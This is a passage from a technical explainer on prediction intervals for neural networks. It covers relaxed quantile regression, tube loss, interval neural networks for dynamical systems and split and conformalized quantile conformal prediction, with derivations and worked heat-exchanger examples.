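Quantile regression also avoids assuming a distribution, and it needs no smoothing. It estimates each bound as a quantile, using the pinball loss:

ρ_q(y, m) = q(y − m) if y ≥ m, and (1 − q)(m − y) if y < m

The upper bound of a 90% interval uses q = 0.95. A reading above the estimate m adds 0.95 per degree to the loss, and a reading below it adds 0.05 per degree. Raising m slightly changes the expected loss in proportion to P(Y ≤ m) − 0.95, so the expected loss is lowest when 95% of readings fall below m. The lower bound uses q = 0.05. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sum of the two losses is a fixed multiple of the interval score. For a 90% interval, a one-degree miss adds as much to that score as 20 degrees of width.

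However, the engineer has to choose the quantiles in advance. In the skewed example, the 5% and 95% quantiles give the 2.94σ interval. The narrowest interval uses the 0% and 90% quantiles, but the engineer would have to know the shape of the errors to choose them. A network can instead learn all quantiles at once, and the engineer can then take the narrowest pair that are 90 percentage points apart. In tests by Pouplin and colleagues on 12 data sets, the coverage of these intervals was within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal level on only five. The narrowest of many estimated intervals is often one that estimation error has made too narrow.

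### Relaxed quantile regression

Pouplin and colleagues' own method, relaxed quantile regression (RQR), fits both bounds together and leaves open which quantiles they are. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds at one operating condition (u is no longer the input). The loss is

κ = (y − l)(y − u)

loss = (c − 1[κ < 0]) κ

where 1[κ < 0] is 1 if κ is negative and 0 otherwise. κ is negative exactly when y lies between the bounds, so the loss is (1 − c)|κ| for a hit and cκ for a miss. For a 90% interval a miss therefore has nine times the weight of a hit with the same |κ|.

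The coverage follows from minimising the expected loss. If Y has density p(y) at this operating condition, the expected loss is

R = c E[(Y − l)(Y − u)] − ∫ (y − l)(y − u) p(y) dy

with the integral running from l to u. Moving a bound also moves a limit of the integral, but the integrand is zero there, so this adds nothing to the derivatives. At the minimum both are zero:

∂R/∂l = −c E[Y − u] + ∫ (y − u) p(y) dy = 0

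∂R/∂u = −c E[Y − l] + ∫ (y − l) p(y) dy = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Y from the expectation and y from the integral:

c(u − l) − (u − l) P(inside) = 0

Since u is greater than l, P(inside) = c. Pouplin and colleagues prove this result in the same way, and the proof does not require the noise to have a particular distribution.

The two equations also determine where the interval lies. Substituting P(inside) = c into the first equation gives E[Y | inside] = E[Y], so the readings inside the interval must have the same mean as all readings. The interval can still be wide. For the skewed errors, it runs from −0.92σ to +2.93σ, wider than even the Gaussian interval. Pouplin and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with skewed noise and 80% nominal coverage, where the mean width was 1.72 for RQR and 1.61 for quantile regression.

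### The price of a width penalty

To get narrower intervals, Pouplin and colleagues add the penalty λ(u − l)²/2. Its derivative is −λ(u − l) with respect to l and +λ(u − l) with respect to u. The subtraction now gives

c(u − l) − (u − l) P(inside) − 2λ(u − l) = 0

P(inside) = c − 2λ

With c = 0.90 and λ = 0.05, the optimum covers only 80%. This matches the result in the RQR paper, which corrects for the shortfall by training with c + 2λ instead of c.

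The correction has a side effect. Let m be the midpoint of the interval and w its width. Then κ = (y − m)² − w²/4. Replacing c by c + 2λ adds 2λκ to the loss, and together with the width penalty this comes to

2λκ + λw²/2 = 2λ(y − m)²

The width cancels in the corrected loss, which leaves plain RQR plus a squared-error penalty on the midpoint. The loss therefore narrows an interval only where pulling the midpoint towards the mean narrows it, as it often does when errors are skewed. In the simulation, the corrected loss reduced the mean width from 1.72 to 1.50.

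The table compares the intervals for the exponential errors. All have 90% coverage except the Gaussian one, which covers 92.9%.

| Interval | From | To | Width | Readings below | Readings above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.64σ | +1.64σ | 3.29σ | 0% | 7.1% |
| Quantile regression, equal tails | −0.95σ | +2.00σ | 2.94σ | 5% | 5% |
| Plain RQR | −0.92σ | +2.93σ | 3.85σ | 8% | 2% |
| Corrected RQR, very large λ | −1.30σ | +1.30σ | 2.61σ | 0% | 10% |
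| Narrowest | −1.00σ | +1.30σ | 2.30σ | 0% | 10% |

A λ of about 0.76 would give the narrowest interval here. The best value depends on the shape of the errors, so the engineer has to search for it on held-out data. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the penalised RQR loss for not keeping coverage and width separate. The paper proposes a loss with separate terms for the squared coverage error, the width and the misses.

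In Pouplin and colleagues' main test, with 12 data sets and a nominal coverage of 90%, penalised RQR always came within 2.5 percentage points of the target. Its average deviation was 0.93 points, compared with 1.45 for quantile regression. Its intervals were the narrowest, or tied for narrowest, on nine data sets, compared with eight for quantile regression. The advantage over the older method is small. One data set, which is close to an engineering use, has 8,192 measurements for predicting the distance between the end of a robot arm and a target. On that data set, RQR gave visibly narrower intervals at the same average coverage.

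### Later repairs

In *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) address a problem with the quality-driven loss at the start of training. If no interval yet contains its observation, the width term is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust the bounds. They therefore use the sum of the distances from each bound to the observation, which pulls both bounds towards the data. In their example, the observation is 24 and the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2, so the sum is 23.9 + 23.8 = 47.7.

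Their method, from Montana State University, uses two networks. The first learns the point prediction by squared error. The second starts from the first one's weights, apart from the last layer, and learns the bounds with the loss

loss = mean( |U − y| + |y − L| ) + λ ( e^(ξ − d_U) + e^(ξ − d_L) )

where d_U and d_L are the average distances to the upper and lower bounds, and ξ is the first network's largest error in the batch. The exponential terms grow quickly when the bounds are closer than ξ. Because one large error could widen every interval in its batch, Morales and Sheppard group readings with similar interval widths together. They also adjust λ automatically, giving more weight to the exponential terms when coverage on the training set is below nominal.

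Because the networks are separate, fitting the intervals does not make the point prediction less accurate. On a synthetic data set, eight benchmarks and one set of crop yields, the method kept its nominal coverage with narrower intervals than three competing methods. *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Epistemic Uncertainty Using Prediction Interval-Generation Neural Networks* (2024) adds initial biases so that the intervals start wide and stay wide for inputs unlike the training data.

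Tube loss, from Anand and colleagues, addresses RQR's sensitivity to outliers. In RQR, κ is the product of a reading's distances from the two bounds, so it grows roughly with the square of a large miss. For an interval 2 °C wide, κ is 1 × 3 = 3 for a reading 1 °C above the upper bound and 10 × 12 = 120 for one 10 °C above. Tube loss grows only in proportion to the distance. In its standard form, each reading affects only the bound on its side of the interval's midpoint. Each degree between the reading and that bound adds c to the loss if the reading is outside the interval and 1 − c if it is inside. The loss is therefore lowest when a share 1 − c of the readings on each side of the midpoint lie outside the interval, which gives a total coverage of c. A setting r moves the dividing line away from the midpoint and so shifts the interval up or down. On one dataset with skewed noise, changing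 r from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the mean width by about 22% with little change in coverage.

To test the effect of outliers, Anand and colleagues added 60 readings, each multiplied by ten, to a set of 3,000. The RQR bounds moved far from the true ones and crossed at one point, while the tube-loss bounds stayed close. RQR takes the larger output as the upper bound, and Pouplin and colleagues had presented this as an advantage because it prevents the bounds from crossing. It does prevent negative widths, but the width is still zero where the two outputs cross, and coverage nearby is poor.

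Anand and colleagues also tested recurrent networks on six time series, training on the first 70% of each series and testing on the rest. With a nominal coverage of 95%, tube loss covered between 94% and 96% on every series. They compared it with QD+, a version of the quality-driven loss from *Prediction Intervals* (2020) that also trains a point prediction. QD+ covered only 79% of a temperature series and 43% of a sunspot series, which shows that a direct method's coverage can fall far below nominal when its training goes wrong.

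*Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, presents tube loss as a remedy for the quality-driven loss's extra settings and difficult optimisation. However, tube loss also has two settings, r and an optional weight on width. Its lead over RQR depends on how strictly coverage is judged. Anand and colleagues count tube loss as the best method on nine of 12 benchmark data sets, under a rule that ranks any method with less than 90% coverage below any method that reaches 90%. RQR fell below 90% on ten of the 12, but always by less than two percentage points, so it would have passed Pouplin and colleagues' test on all 12.

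### From the optimum to new readings

The derivation of RQR's coverage uses the true distribution of readings at each operating condition. A training record contains only a sample from that distribution, and this alone makes intervals too narrow. Suppose an engineer takes 20 independent readings at one condition and draws the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest. The interval contains 18 of the 20 readings, or 90%, but its chance of containing the next reading averages only 17/21, or 81%, whatever the distribution. With 1,000 readings, an interval from the 51st-lowest to the 51st-highest has an expected coverage of 89.8%, so the shortfall almost disappears.

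Pouplin and colleagues state that RQR has no such bias at any sample size. Their proof treats the fitted bounds as if they did not depend on the data. But the readings that determine the bounds also count as hits, as in the example with 20 readings.

A flexible network makes this worse. If both bounds pass through every training reading, the pinball loss and the width of every interval are zero, and almost any new reading will fall outside its interval. The RQR loss is zero even if only one bound passes through each reading, wherever the other bound is. Milder overfitting is common. In simulations by Pearce and colleagues, intervals from single networks trained with LUBE, quality-driven or mean-variance losses all covered somewhat less than the nominal 95% of new data.

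A validation set is the usual protection against overfitting. For each combination of settings, Pouplin and colleagues keep the version of the network with the narrowest intervals among those that reach the target coverage on validation data. This selection favours versions that reached the target partly by luck, so coverage on new data can fall short. A separate calibration set can correct the shortfall.

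The other gap concerns networks that cannot set the bounds freely at every operating condition, because they are too small or lack a relevant input. Quantile regression then still gets the average right. If training can add a constant to each output, then at the optimum 5% of all readings lie above the upper bound and 5% below the lower one, averaged over the conditions in the training distribution. For RQR, the same subtraction as before, averaged over operating conditions, gives

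E[ w(x) (c − P(inside | x)) ] = 0

where w(x) is the width at condition x. What equals c is thus an average in which wide intervals count for more. Suppose the heat exchanger spends half its time at low flow, with intervals 1 °C wide that cover 81%, and half at high flow, with intervals 3 °C wide that cover 93%. The weighted average is (1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.93)/4 = 0.90, as the loss requires, but the actual average coverage is only 87%.

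Pouplin and colleagues' second penalty happens to address this by penalising correlation between the width of an interval and whether it contains its observation. If that correlation is zero, the weighted and ordinary averages are equal. On the robot-arm data, the penalty made coverage similar for narrow and wide intervals, as intended. When both methods used the penalty, RQR had a lower correlation than quantile regression on eight of nine data sets. However, zero correlation does not ensure pointwise coverage. If the intervals at low and high flow are equally wide but cover 99% and 81% of observations respectively, the correlation is zero and the penalty has no effect.

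## Networks whose weights are intervals

An interval neural network (INN) has a range of values for every weight and bias, so its output is also a range. The direct methods of the last section instead use ordinary networks with two outputs. *Introducing Interval Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware System Identification* (Ferah and Kumbasar, 2025) applied the INN design to dynamical systems, and *Beyond Prediction* (Ferah and Kumbasar, May 2026) extended it.

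### Interval arithmetic in one neuron

Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and their upper ends. For multiplication one has to compare all four products of the ends, because a negative factor turns the larger end into the smaller result:

[a₁, a₂] + [b₁, b₂] = [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂]

[a₁, a₂] − [b₁, b₂] = [a₁ − b₂, a₂ − b₁]

[a₁, a₂] × [b₁, b₂] = [smallest, largest] of a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁, a₂b₂

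Take a neuron with one input x = 2, a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, a bias between −0.1 and 0.1, and the activation function tanh. The input is a known number, so it enters as an interval of zero width:

weight × input: [0.4, 0.6] × [2, 2] = [0.8, 1.2]

plus bias: [0.8, 1.2] + [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.7, 1.3]

activation: tanh [0.7, 1.3] = [0.60, 0.86]

Since tanh always increases, we only need to apply it to the two ends of the interval. Suppose the output neuron has a weight between −1.1 and −0.9 and a bias of exactly 1. Multiplying each end of the weight interval by each end of the tanh interval gives −0.66, −0.95, −0.54 and −0.78, so the output interval is [1 − 0.95, 1 − 0.54], or [0.05, 0.46]. An ordinary network with the middle value of every weight would output 0.24.

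Before the activation, the first neuron's interval extends 0.1 × |x| + 0.1 to each side. Uncertainty in a weight widens the interval in proportion to |x|, while uncertainty in a bias adds the same width everywhere. If inputs are scaled to have mean zero, a one-layer INN would therefore have its narrowest intervals at average inputs, whether or not the plant is most predictable there. Additional layers loosen this restriction, but an INN still makes assumptions about how the width varies, even if it assumes no probability distribution.

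### From point weights to interval weights

Ferah and Kumbasar start from an ordinary network and give each weight θ two margins:

θ becomes [θ − Δ₁, θ + Δ₂], with Δ₁ ≥ 0 and Δ₂ ≥ 0

The margins can differ, so the output interval need not be symmetric. It always contains the point prediction, because θ lies in its interval. Where the point prediction is poor, this can make the output interval wider than the readings require. If the network predicts 64.1 °C and the readings at that condition lie between 65.0 and 66.6 °C, an interval 1.6 °C wide would contain all the readings, but the INN's interval must also include 64.1 °C, so it has to be at least 2.5 °C wide to contain them.

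Interval arithmetic guarantees that the output interval contains the output of every network whose weights lie in the chosen ranges, but not that it contains the plant's true output. In the example above, a true output of 0.9 would lie far outside [0.05, 0.46] even though the arithmetic is correct. If all margins were zero, the guarantee would still hold, but the interval would be a single point that misses nearly every observation.

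Coverage therefore has to come from training. Ferah and Kumbasar fit the margins with the width-penalised RQR loss, so an INN is a direct method like those in the last section, and its coverage can fall short on new data for the same reasons. Their equations also omit Pouplin and colleagues' correction for the width penalty, so coverage tends to fall below the nominal level.

The output interval can also be wider than the true range of outputs from the networks in the box. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (Tretiak, Schollmeyer and Ferson, 2022) illustrates the cause, known as the dependency problem, with x − x. If x lies between 1 and 2, the difference is zero, but interval arithmetic gives [1, 2] − [1, 2] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. The same happens in a network when an uncertain value reaches the output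 by two routes. Training can compensate by choosing smaller margins, at least if the extra width does not feed back into the next time step.

### The interval LSTM and the interval neural ODE

Ferah and Kumbasar built interval versions of two networks that engineers often use for dynamical systems. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a hidden state h and a cell state s from one time step to the next:

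s(k) = f(k) s(k − 1) + i(k) q(k)

h(k) = o(k) tanh s(k)

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old cell state stays, how much of the new content q enters, and how much of the result passes on. All four quantities depend on weights, so in the interval LSTM they are intervals. Suppose the old cell state is exactly 0.5, f is [0.7, 0.8], i is [0.2, 0.3], q is [−0.1, 0.4] and o is [0.5, 0.6]. Then

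s(k) = [0.35, 0.40] + [−0.03, 0.12] = [0.32, 0.52]

h(k) = [0.5, 0.6] × [0.31, 0.48] = [0.15, 0.29]

A final layer with interval weights turns h(k) into the prediction interval.

A neural ODE, named after ordinary differential equations, is a network that models the rate at which the state changes. Ferah and Kumbasar use Euler's method, which adds one increment per time step:

h(k) = h(k − 1) + g(x(k); θ)

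In the interval version the increment is an interval.

### The reset at every step

The old cell state in the LSTM example was a single number, although the previous step had produced an interval, because it came from an ordinary network with the weights θ that runs alongside the INN. Before each step, the interval LSTM takes its previous output, hidden state and cell state from this network as point values. For the neural ODE, Ferah and Kumbasar's equations reset only the previous output, but the introduction to *Beyond Prediction* describes both the interval LSTM and the interval neural ODE as taking the hidden states from the ordinary network too.

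Ferah and Kumbasar describe this as a way to propagate uncertainty through time, but the LSTM equations don't carry interval widths from one step to the next. The width at step 500 depends on the inputs and the simulated state at that step, and the intervals don't widen simply because the simulation has run longer.

The actual errors do build up. In the earlier example, where 90% of each temperature error carries into the next step and wrong weights add a constant error, the standard deviation of the total error rises from 0.1 °C at the first step to almost 1 °C at the 40th. A constant-width interval that covers 90% on average over those 40 steps covers more than 99% at step 5 and only about 83% at step 40.

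Training partly accounts for accumulating errors, because it also runs in simulation mode, on windows of 30 to 80 steps cut from the record. The margins therefore grow large enough to cover the errors that typically build up within a window. However, the margins do not depend on the position within a window, and the loss does not include errors that take longer than a window to develop.

### Training the margins

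In the two-stage method, which Ferah and Kumbasar call the cascade INN (C-INN), an ordinary network first learns the point prediction by minimizing squared error. Its weights then stay fixed while the interval loss trains the margins. Adding intervals therefore doesn't make the point prediction less accurate, but the intervals have to be built around it.

The one-stage method of 2026, the joint INN (J-INN), trains everything from the start. The interval loss alone adjusts the margins, while the weights θ follow a weighted sum:

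loss = s₁ × (squared error) + s₂ × (interval loss), with s₁ + s₂ = 1

The weights can now shift the point prediction to where a narrower interval fits around it. Ferah and Kumbasar report that J-INN generally gave better intervals and C-INN better point predictions.

GradNorm adjusts s₁ and s₂ during training so that neither loss dominates. It compares how far each loss has fallen since the start. Suppose the squared error is down to 20% of its first value and the interval loss to 60%. Relative to their average of 40%, these are 0.5 and 1.5. GradNorm raises both numbers to a power β and changes s₁ and s₂ until the sizes of the two gradients, measured on the weights of the second-to-last layer, are in that proportion. With β = 1, the target gradient for the interval loss is three times as large as that for the squared error. With β = 0.1, which Ferah and Kumbasar use for several data sets,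 it is only about 12% larger.

The margins must not become negative, but the usual training algorithms can move a parameter to any value. Ferah and Kumbasar therefore train an unrestricted number Δ′ and compute the margin from it in one of two ways:

Δ = |Δ′| or Δ = max(0, Δ′)

The second function is called ReLU. If Δ′ is 0.02 and a training step lowers it by 0.05, to −0.03, the absolute value gives a margin of 0.03, which training can keep adjusting, whereas ReLU sets both the margin and its gradient to zero, so the weight may stay a single number. This probably explains why ReLU left fewer weights uncertain in Ferah and Kumbasar's networks. In both papers, the absolute value usually gave coverage closer to the target, which both attribute to more stable training.

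The starting values may make this worse. Ferah and Kumbasar set each margin to a multiple r of its weight, with r = 1 throughout the neural ODE. A weight of 0.5 then starts as the interval [0, 1]. But a weight of −0.5 gets a margin of −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero with no gradient. If the software follows the formula literally, no weight that starts negative can become an interval in the ReLU versions.

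### Where the width sits

To see which parts of the network hold the uncertainty, Ferah and Kumbasar introduced a measure called elasticity. For a single weight it is the width of the interval divided by the size of the weight:

elasticity = (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / |θ|

A weight of 0.5 with the interval [0.4, 0.6] has an elasticity of 0.4. They take values near zero to mean that a weight is well determined and values above 1 to mean that it is highly uncertain. In their 2025 heat-exchanger model, the weights attached to y(k − 2), the output two steps earlier, had the highest elasticity.

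*Beyond Prediction* adds channel-wise elasticity, the total elasticity of all the weights that leave one input or neuron. Ferah and Kumbasar applied it to a magnetorheological damper, a shock absorber whose fluid stiffens in a magnetic field. In the neural ODE trained with absolute values, C-INN placed most of the elasticity on the constant bias term, which amounts to a nearly constant margin around the prediction. J-INN spread it over the inputs, especially the previous output and previous control input, so its intervals can vary more with the operating condition.

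Elasticity is a doubtful measure of how much a weight widens an interval, because it divides by the weight. A weight of 0.01 with margins of 0.01 has an elasticity of 2 but moves the sum by at most 0.01 for an input of 1. A weight of 2 with margins of 0.2 has an elasticity of only 0.2 but can move the sum by up to 0.2 for the same input. Ferah and Kumbasar also interpret the spread-out pattern as uncertainty about the model, but the loss depends only on where the observations fall, so a noisy sensor can widen the margins just as a badly fitted model can.

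### Interval growth through recurrence

Without the reset, the interval from each step would be the input to the next. Suppose a neural ODE has learned that the state falls by 10% per step, h(k) = h(k − 1) − 0.1 h(k − 1). Any error in the state then shrinks by 10% per step. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of h(k − 1) as unrelated and adds their widths, so the interval grows by 10% per step. After 40 steps the real error has fallen to 1.5% of its initial size, but the interval is 45 times as wide as at the start.

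Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, analyse this growth in general. Interval bound propagation is a way to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. It sends a range of inputs through a network with fixed weights, using the same arithmetic as an INN. One of their examples has two states and an input x(k) between −ε and ε:

h₁(k) = 0.6 h₁(k − 1) + 0.6 h₂(k − 1) + 0.5 x(k)

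h₂(k) = −0.6 h₁(k − 1) + 0.6 h₂(k − 1) + 0.5 x(k)

Each step turns the pair (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by 15%. Starting from zero, the states never get further than 4.7ε from the origin. In interval arithmetic, the minus sign does not reduce the width. If both intervals extend r to each side, then after one step they extend 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε, which gives

r(k) = 2.5ε (1.2^k − 1)

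After 40 steps, the intervals extend about 3,700ε to each side. Two intervals describe an upright rectangle. At each step, the system rotates this rectangle, and interval arithmetic encloses the result in a larger upright one. Numerical analysts call this growth the wrapping effect. A disk does not need enlarging when it rotates, and Xie and Alanwar show that disks stay within 4.7ε in this example.

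They also construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which actual differences shrink to zero, while the width of the hidden-state interval converges to at least 0.94, nearly half of the possible range from −1 to 1. This happens however small ε is, so more precise inputs only delay the growth.

Trained networks behave similarly. Xie and Alanwar trained LSTMs and the related gated recurrent units to classify film reviews. For the median review, real differences shrank from word to word, while the growth rates of the intervals correspond to factors of 1.17 to 2.3 per word. They then used the intervals to measure how large a change to one word's numerical representation could be proved harmless. For a word 16 steps before the end, this was at most about a ten-thousandth of the value for the last word, and for words 128 or more steps back, no change could be proved harmless. These networks have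 fixed weights and classify text, but an INN without the reset would use the same arithmetic, and its weights would add width at every step. Its margins would probably have to be tiny to keep the later intervals usable, which would leave the early ones too narrow.

Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Interval Neural Networks* of the same growth from layer to layer in very deep networks, and suggest training slowly or using interval weights only in the last few layers. Ferah and Kumbasar similarly set the margins on the LSTM's recurrent weights to zero in their 2025 experiments on the damper.

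The growth is not inevitable. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals stay exact from step to step if each state depends only on its own previous value, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, plus an input term. Suppose the factor lies between 0.88 and 0.92, the input term lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the state starts at exactly 10. The true limits of the state, which the intervals match, are [9.7, 10.3] after one step and [9.4, 10.6] after two, and they level off at [7.5, 13.75]. An INN with this kind of recurrence could let uncertainty build up without a reset, though the factors would also need narrow intervals. Mamba, a recent sequence model, has such a recurrence, but the LSTM does not.

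### What each interval should contain

Other researchers use interval networks for different purposes. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish estimating how uncertain a prediction is from propagating a known range of inputs through a model. Both produce a lower and an upper bound.

| Design | What starts out uncertain | What the output interval should contain |
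|---|---|---|
| Ferah and Kumbasar | weights and biases | a future observation, with probability c |
| Oala and colleagues | weights and biases | the true value, with no chosen probability |
| Tretiak and colleagues | measured outputs | every regression line that fits some possible set of true measurements |
| Faza and colleagues | inputs | every output of a deterministic model over the input range |
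| Xie and Alanwar | inputs | every output of the trained network over the input range |

The design of Oala and colleagues is closest to the INNs above. They built it for medical image reconstruction, and it also places intervals around the weights of a trained network. Their loss is the squared distance by which a value misses its interval, plus β times the width. At the minimum, raising the upper bound slightly must add as much width penalty as it saves in misses, so the average distance above the upper bound is β/2. The same holds below the lower bound, and the average total distance is β. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 1/m of the values can then lie more than mβ outside:

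P{ L − mβ < y < U + mβ } ≥ 1 − 1/m

To guarantee 90% coverage, the engineer would have to extend the interval by 10β at each end. The inequality assumes that training has reached the minimum, and it applies only to the distribution of the training data. On an artificial signal-recovery problem with β = 0.002, the intervals contained 89% of the true values without any extension. This coverage resulted from the choice of β, whereas Ferah and Kumbasar set the coverage target in advance.

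Tretiak and colleagues deal with measurements known only as ranges. Suppose an engineer takes 100 readings at one flow, and each may be off by up to 0.5 °C in an unknown direction. The average may also be off by up to 0.5 °C, because all the errors could point the same way. Independent random errors would mostly cancel, but here the errors may not be independent. The resulting interval encloses the possible regression lines but does not account for the scatter of the readings around the line, so a new reading can easily fall outside it.

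Faza and colleagues use a neural network to replace a slow simulation, such as a finite-element model of a structure. If a beam bends by 10 mm at a stiffness of 200 GPa, and the deflection is inversely proportional to stiffness, a range of 190 to 210 GPa gives deflections from 9.5 to 10.5 mm. Finding such limits normally takes two optimisations for every point of the structure. Their networks learn to output the limits directly. The loss measures the distance to the correct limits and contains no coverage target. None of these designs builds physical laws into the interval network itself, though Ferah and Kumbasar name doing so as a next step.

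Faza and colleagues also report PICP, but they define it as the share of the correct interval that the predicted interval overlaps. A PICP of 0.95 therefore means that the predicted interval covers 95% of the range of possible deflections. It does not indicate how many measured deflections would fall inside that interval.

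## Setting the coverage on held-out data

Probability models, directly trained bounds and interval weights can all miss their stated coverage on new readings. Conformal prediction corrects this after training, using the network's errors on a held-out calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one.

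This approach is useful because it guarantees average coverage of at least the nominal value under few assumptions. The guarantee holds for any error distribution, even if the network is badly wrong and the calibration set is small. It requires only that the calibration readings and the new reading be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent readings from the same distribution meet this condition.

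### Split conformal prediction

The original method had to retrain the model for every candidate value of the new reading. The split version, which dates from 2002, trains only once:

1. Divide the readings at random into a training set and a calibration set of n readings, here n = 99.
2. Train the network on the training set alone.
3. Calculate the error |y − ŷ| for each calibration reading.
4. Sort the errors and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)c⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For c = 0.90, k = 100 × 0.90 = 90, so take the 90th smallest error and call it q.
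5. Give each new reading the interval ŷ ± q.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.9 °C and the network predicts an outlet temperature of 64.1 °C, the 90% interval runs from 63.2 to 65.0 °C.

The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because it counts the new reading along with the n calibration readings. This matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 errors, k is 19 instead of 18. With eight errors, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration errors, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

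The proof takes a few lines. Suppose no two errors are equal, and let R be the rank of the new error among all n + 1 errors, counted from the smallest. Because the readings are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. If R is at most k, fewer than k calibration errors lie below the new one, so it is smaller than q and the reading falls inside its interval. If R is greater than k, at least k calibration errors lie below it and the reading falls outside. Hence

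P(inside) = P(R ≤ k) = k/(n + 1) ≥ c

With 99 errors, the probability is exactly 90/100. In general, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, though equal errors can add more.

The proof holds however poor the network is. A network that always predicts the plant's mean temperature would also get 90% coverage, but with very wide intervals. The proof does require that the calibration readings influence the network no more than the new reading does. This rules out using them to fit weights, to decide when to stop training or to choose between networks. Dewolf and colleagues deliberately calibrated several models on the data used to train them. Coverage fell sharply for some of them, because errors on training data are smaller than errors on new data.

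### Coverage with one calibration set

The 90% in the proof is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. With the one set actually drawn, coverage may be higher or lower. It equals F(q), where F(e) is the probability that a new error is at most e. If the errors are independent and continuous, F turns each of them into a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of n such numbers. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses this argument to derive the distribution

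coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk (2012). The result requires slightly more than exchangeability. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), the data must be independent and come from one distribution, and no two scores can be equal.

For 99 errors and c = 0.90, the distribution is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The table gives the spread for three sizes of calibration set.

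| Calibration errors | Error that sets the width | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | below 0.01% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an engineer draws a bad calibration set. For a safety limit, the tail may matter more. One remedy is to choose a larger error from the sorted list, which widens the intervals. Choosing the 95th smallest of 99 errors raises average coverage to 95%, and about 97% of calibration sets then give at least 90% coverage.

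### Correcting bounds that already vary

The interval ŷ ± q has the same width at every operating condition, even where the plant is noisier.

One way around this is to use a network that also predicts a standard deviation σ(x). The engineer divides each calibration error by σ(x), takes the k-th smallest ratio as q, and uses the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x). The measured q replaces the z of the Gaussian interval. If the errors are normal and σ is 10% too small everywhere, q is about 1.83 instead of 1.645, which raises coverage from 86% to 90%. For the skewed exponential errors of the earlier examples, q is about 1.30, which gives the right total coverage, although all the misses are still on the high side.

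Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out a weakness when σ comes from a second model fitted to the training errors. A large network can make those errors almost zero, so they reveal little about where new errors will be large. Their own method starts from two learned bounds, L(x) and U(x), and gives each calibration reading the score

s = max( L(x) − y, y − U(x) )

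A miss has a positive score, its distance outside the interval. A hit has a negative score, whose size is the distance to the nearer bound. With q again the k-th smallest score, the corrected interval is

[ L(x) − q, U(x) + q ]

The same proof applies because it uses only the ranks of the scores. If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and the correction narrows them.

The invented record of ten outlet temperatures can serve as a small calibration set if we assume its readings are exchangeable. Reading 5 has a score of 0.1 °C, reading 9 has a score of 0.9 °C, and the eight hits have scores between −0.9 and −0.6 °C. For 90% coverage, k = ⌈11 × 0.90⌉ = 10, so each bound moves outwards by the largest score, 0.9 °C. The mean width grows from 2.1 to 3.9 °C, which shows that a single bad miss can nearly double the width when there are so few readings. For 80% coverage, k is 9, each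 bound moves outwards by only 0.1 °C, and the mean width is 2.3 °C.

Romano and colleagues designed the method for quantile regression, but they note that it can also be applied to other networks that produce intervals, including the quality-driven networks of Pearce and colleagues. It would work equally well on an interval neural network, which also outputs two bounds.

The tests used 11 data sets, with 20 random splits of each and a nominal coverage of 90%. The corrected methods set aside half of their training data for calibration.

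| Neural-network method | Average coverage | Average width (outputs scaled to a mean size of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-width conformal | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error size | 89.95% | 1.81 |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Quantile regression, corrected | 90.05% | 1.40 |

The corrected quantile intervals were narrower than the uncorrected ones even though their network had half as much training data. Romano and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the correction removes any over-coverage. They also suggest that the coverage guarantee let them tune the quantiles for narrow intervals, since the correction would restore any lost coverage.

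With the score above, misses can fall on either side of the interval in any proportion. When only one side is dangerous, the engineer can calibrate the two bounds separately. With 99 calibration readings, the engineer shifts the upper bound by the 95th smallest value of y − U(x), and a new reading then exceeds the shifted bound with a probability of at most 5%. In the experiments, this stronger guarantee increased the average width from 1.40 to 1.58, which may be worthwhile for a plant that must not overheat.

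### Recalibrating a whole distribution

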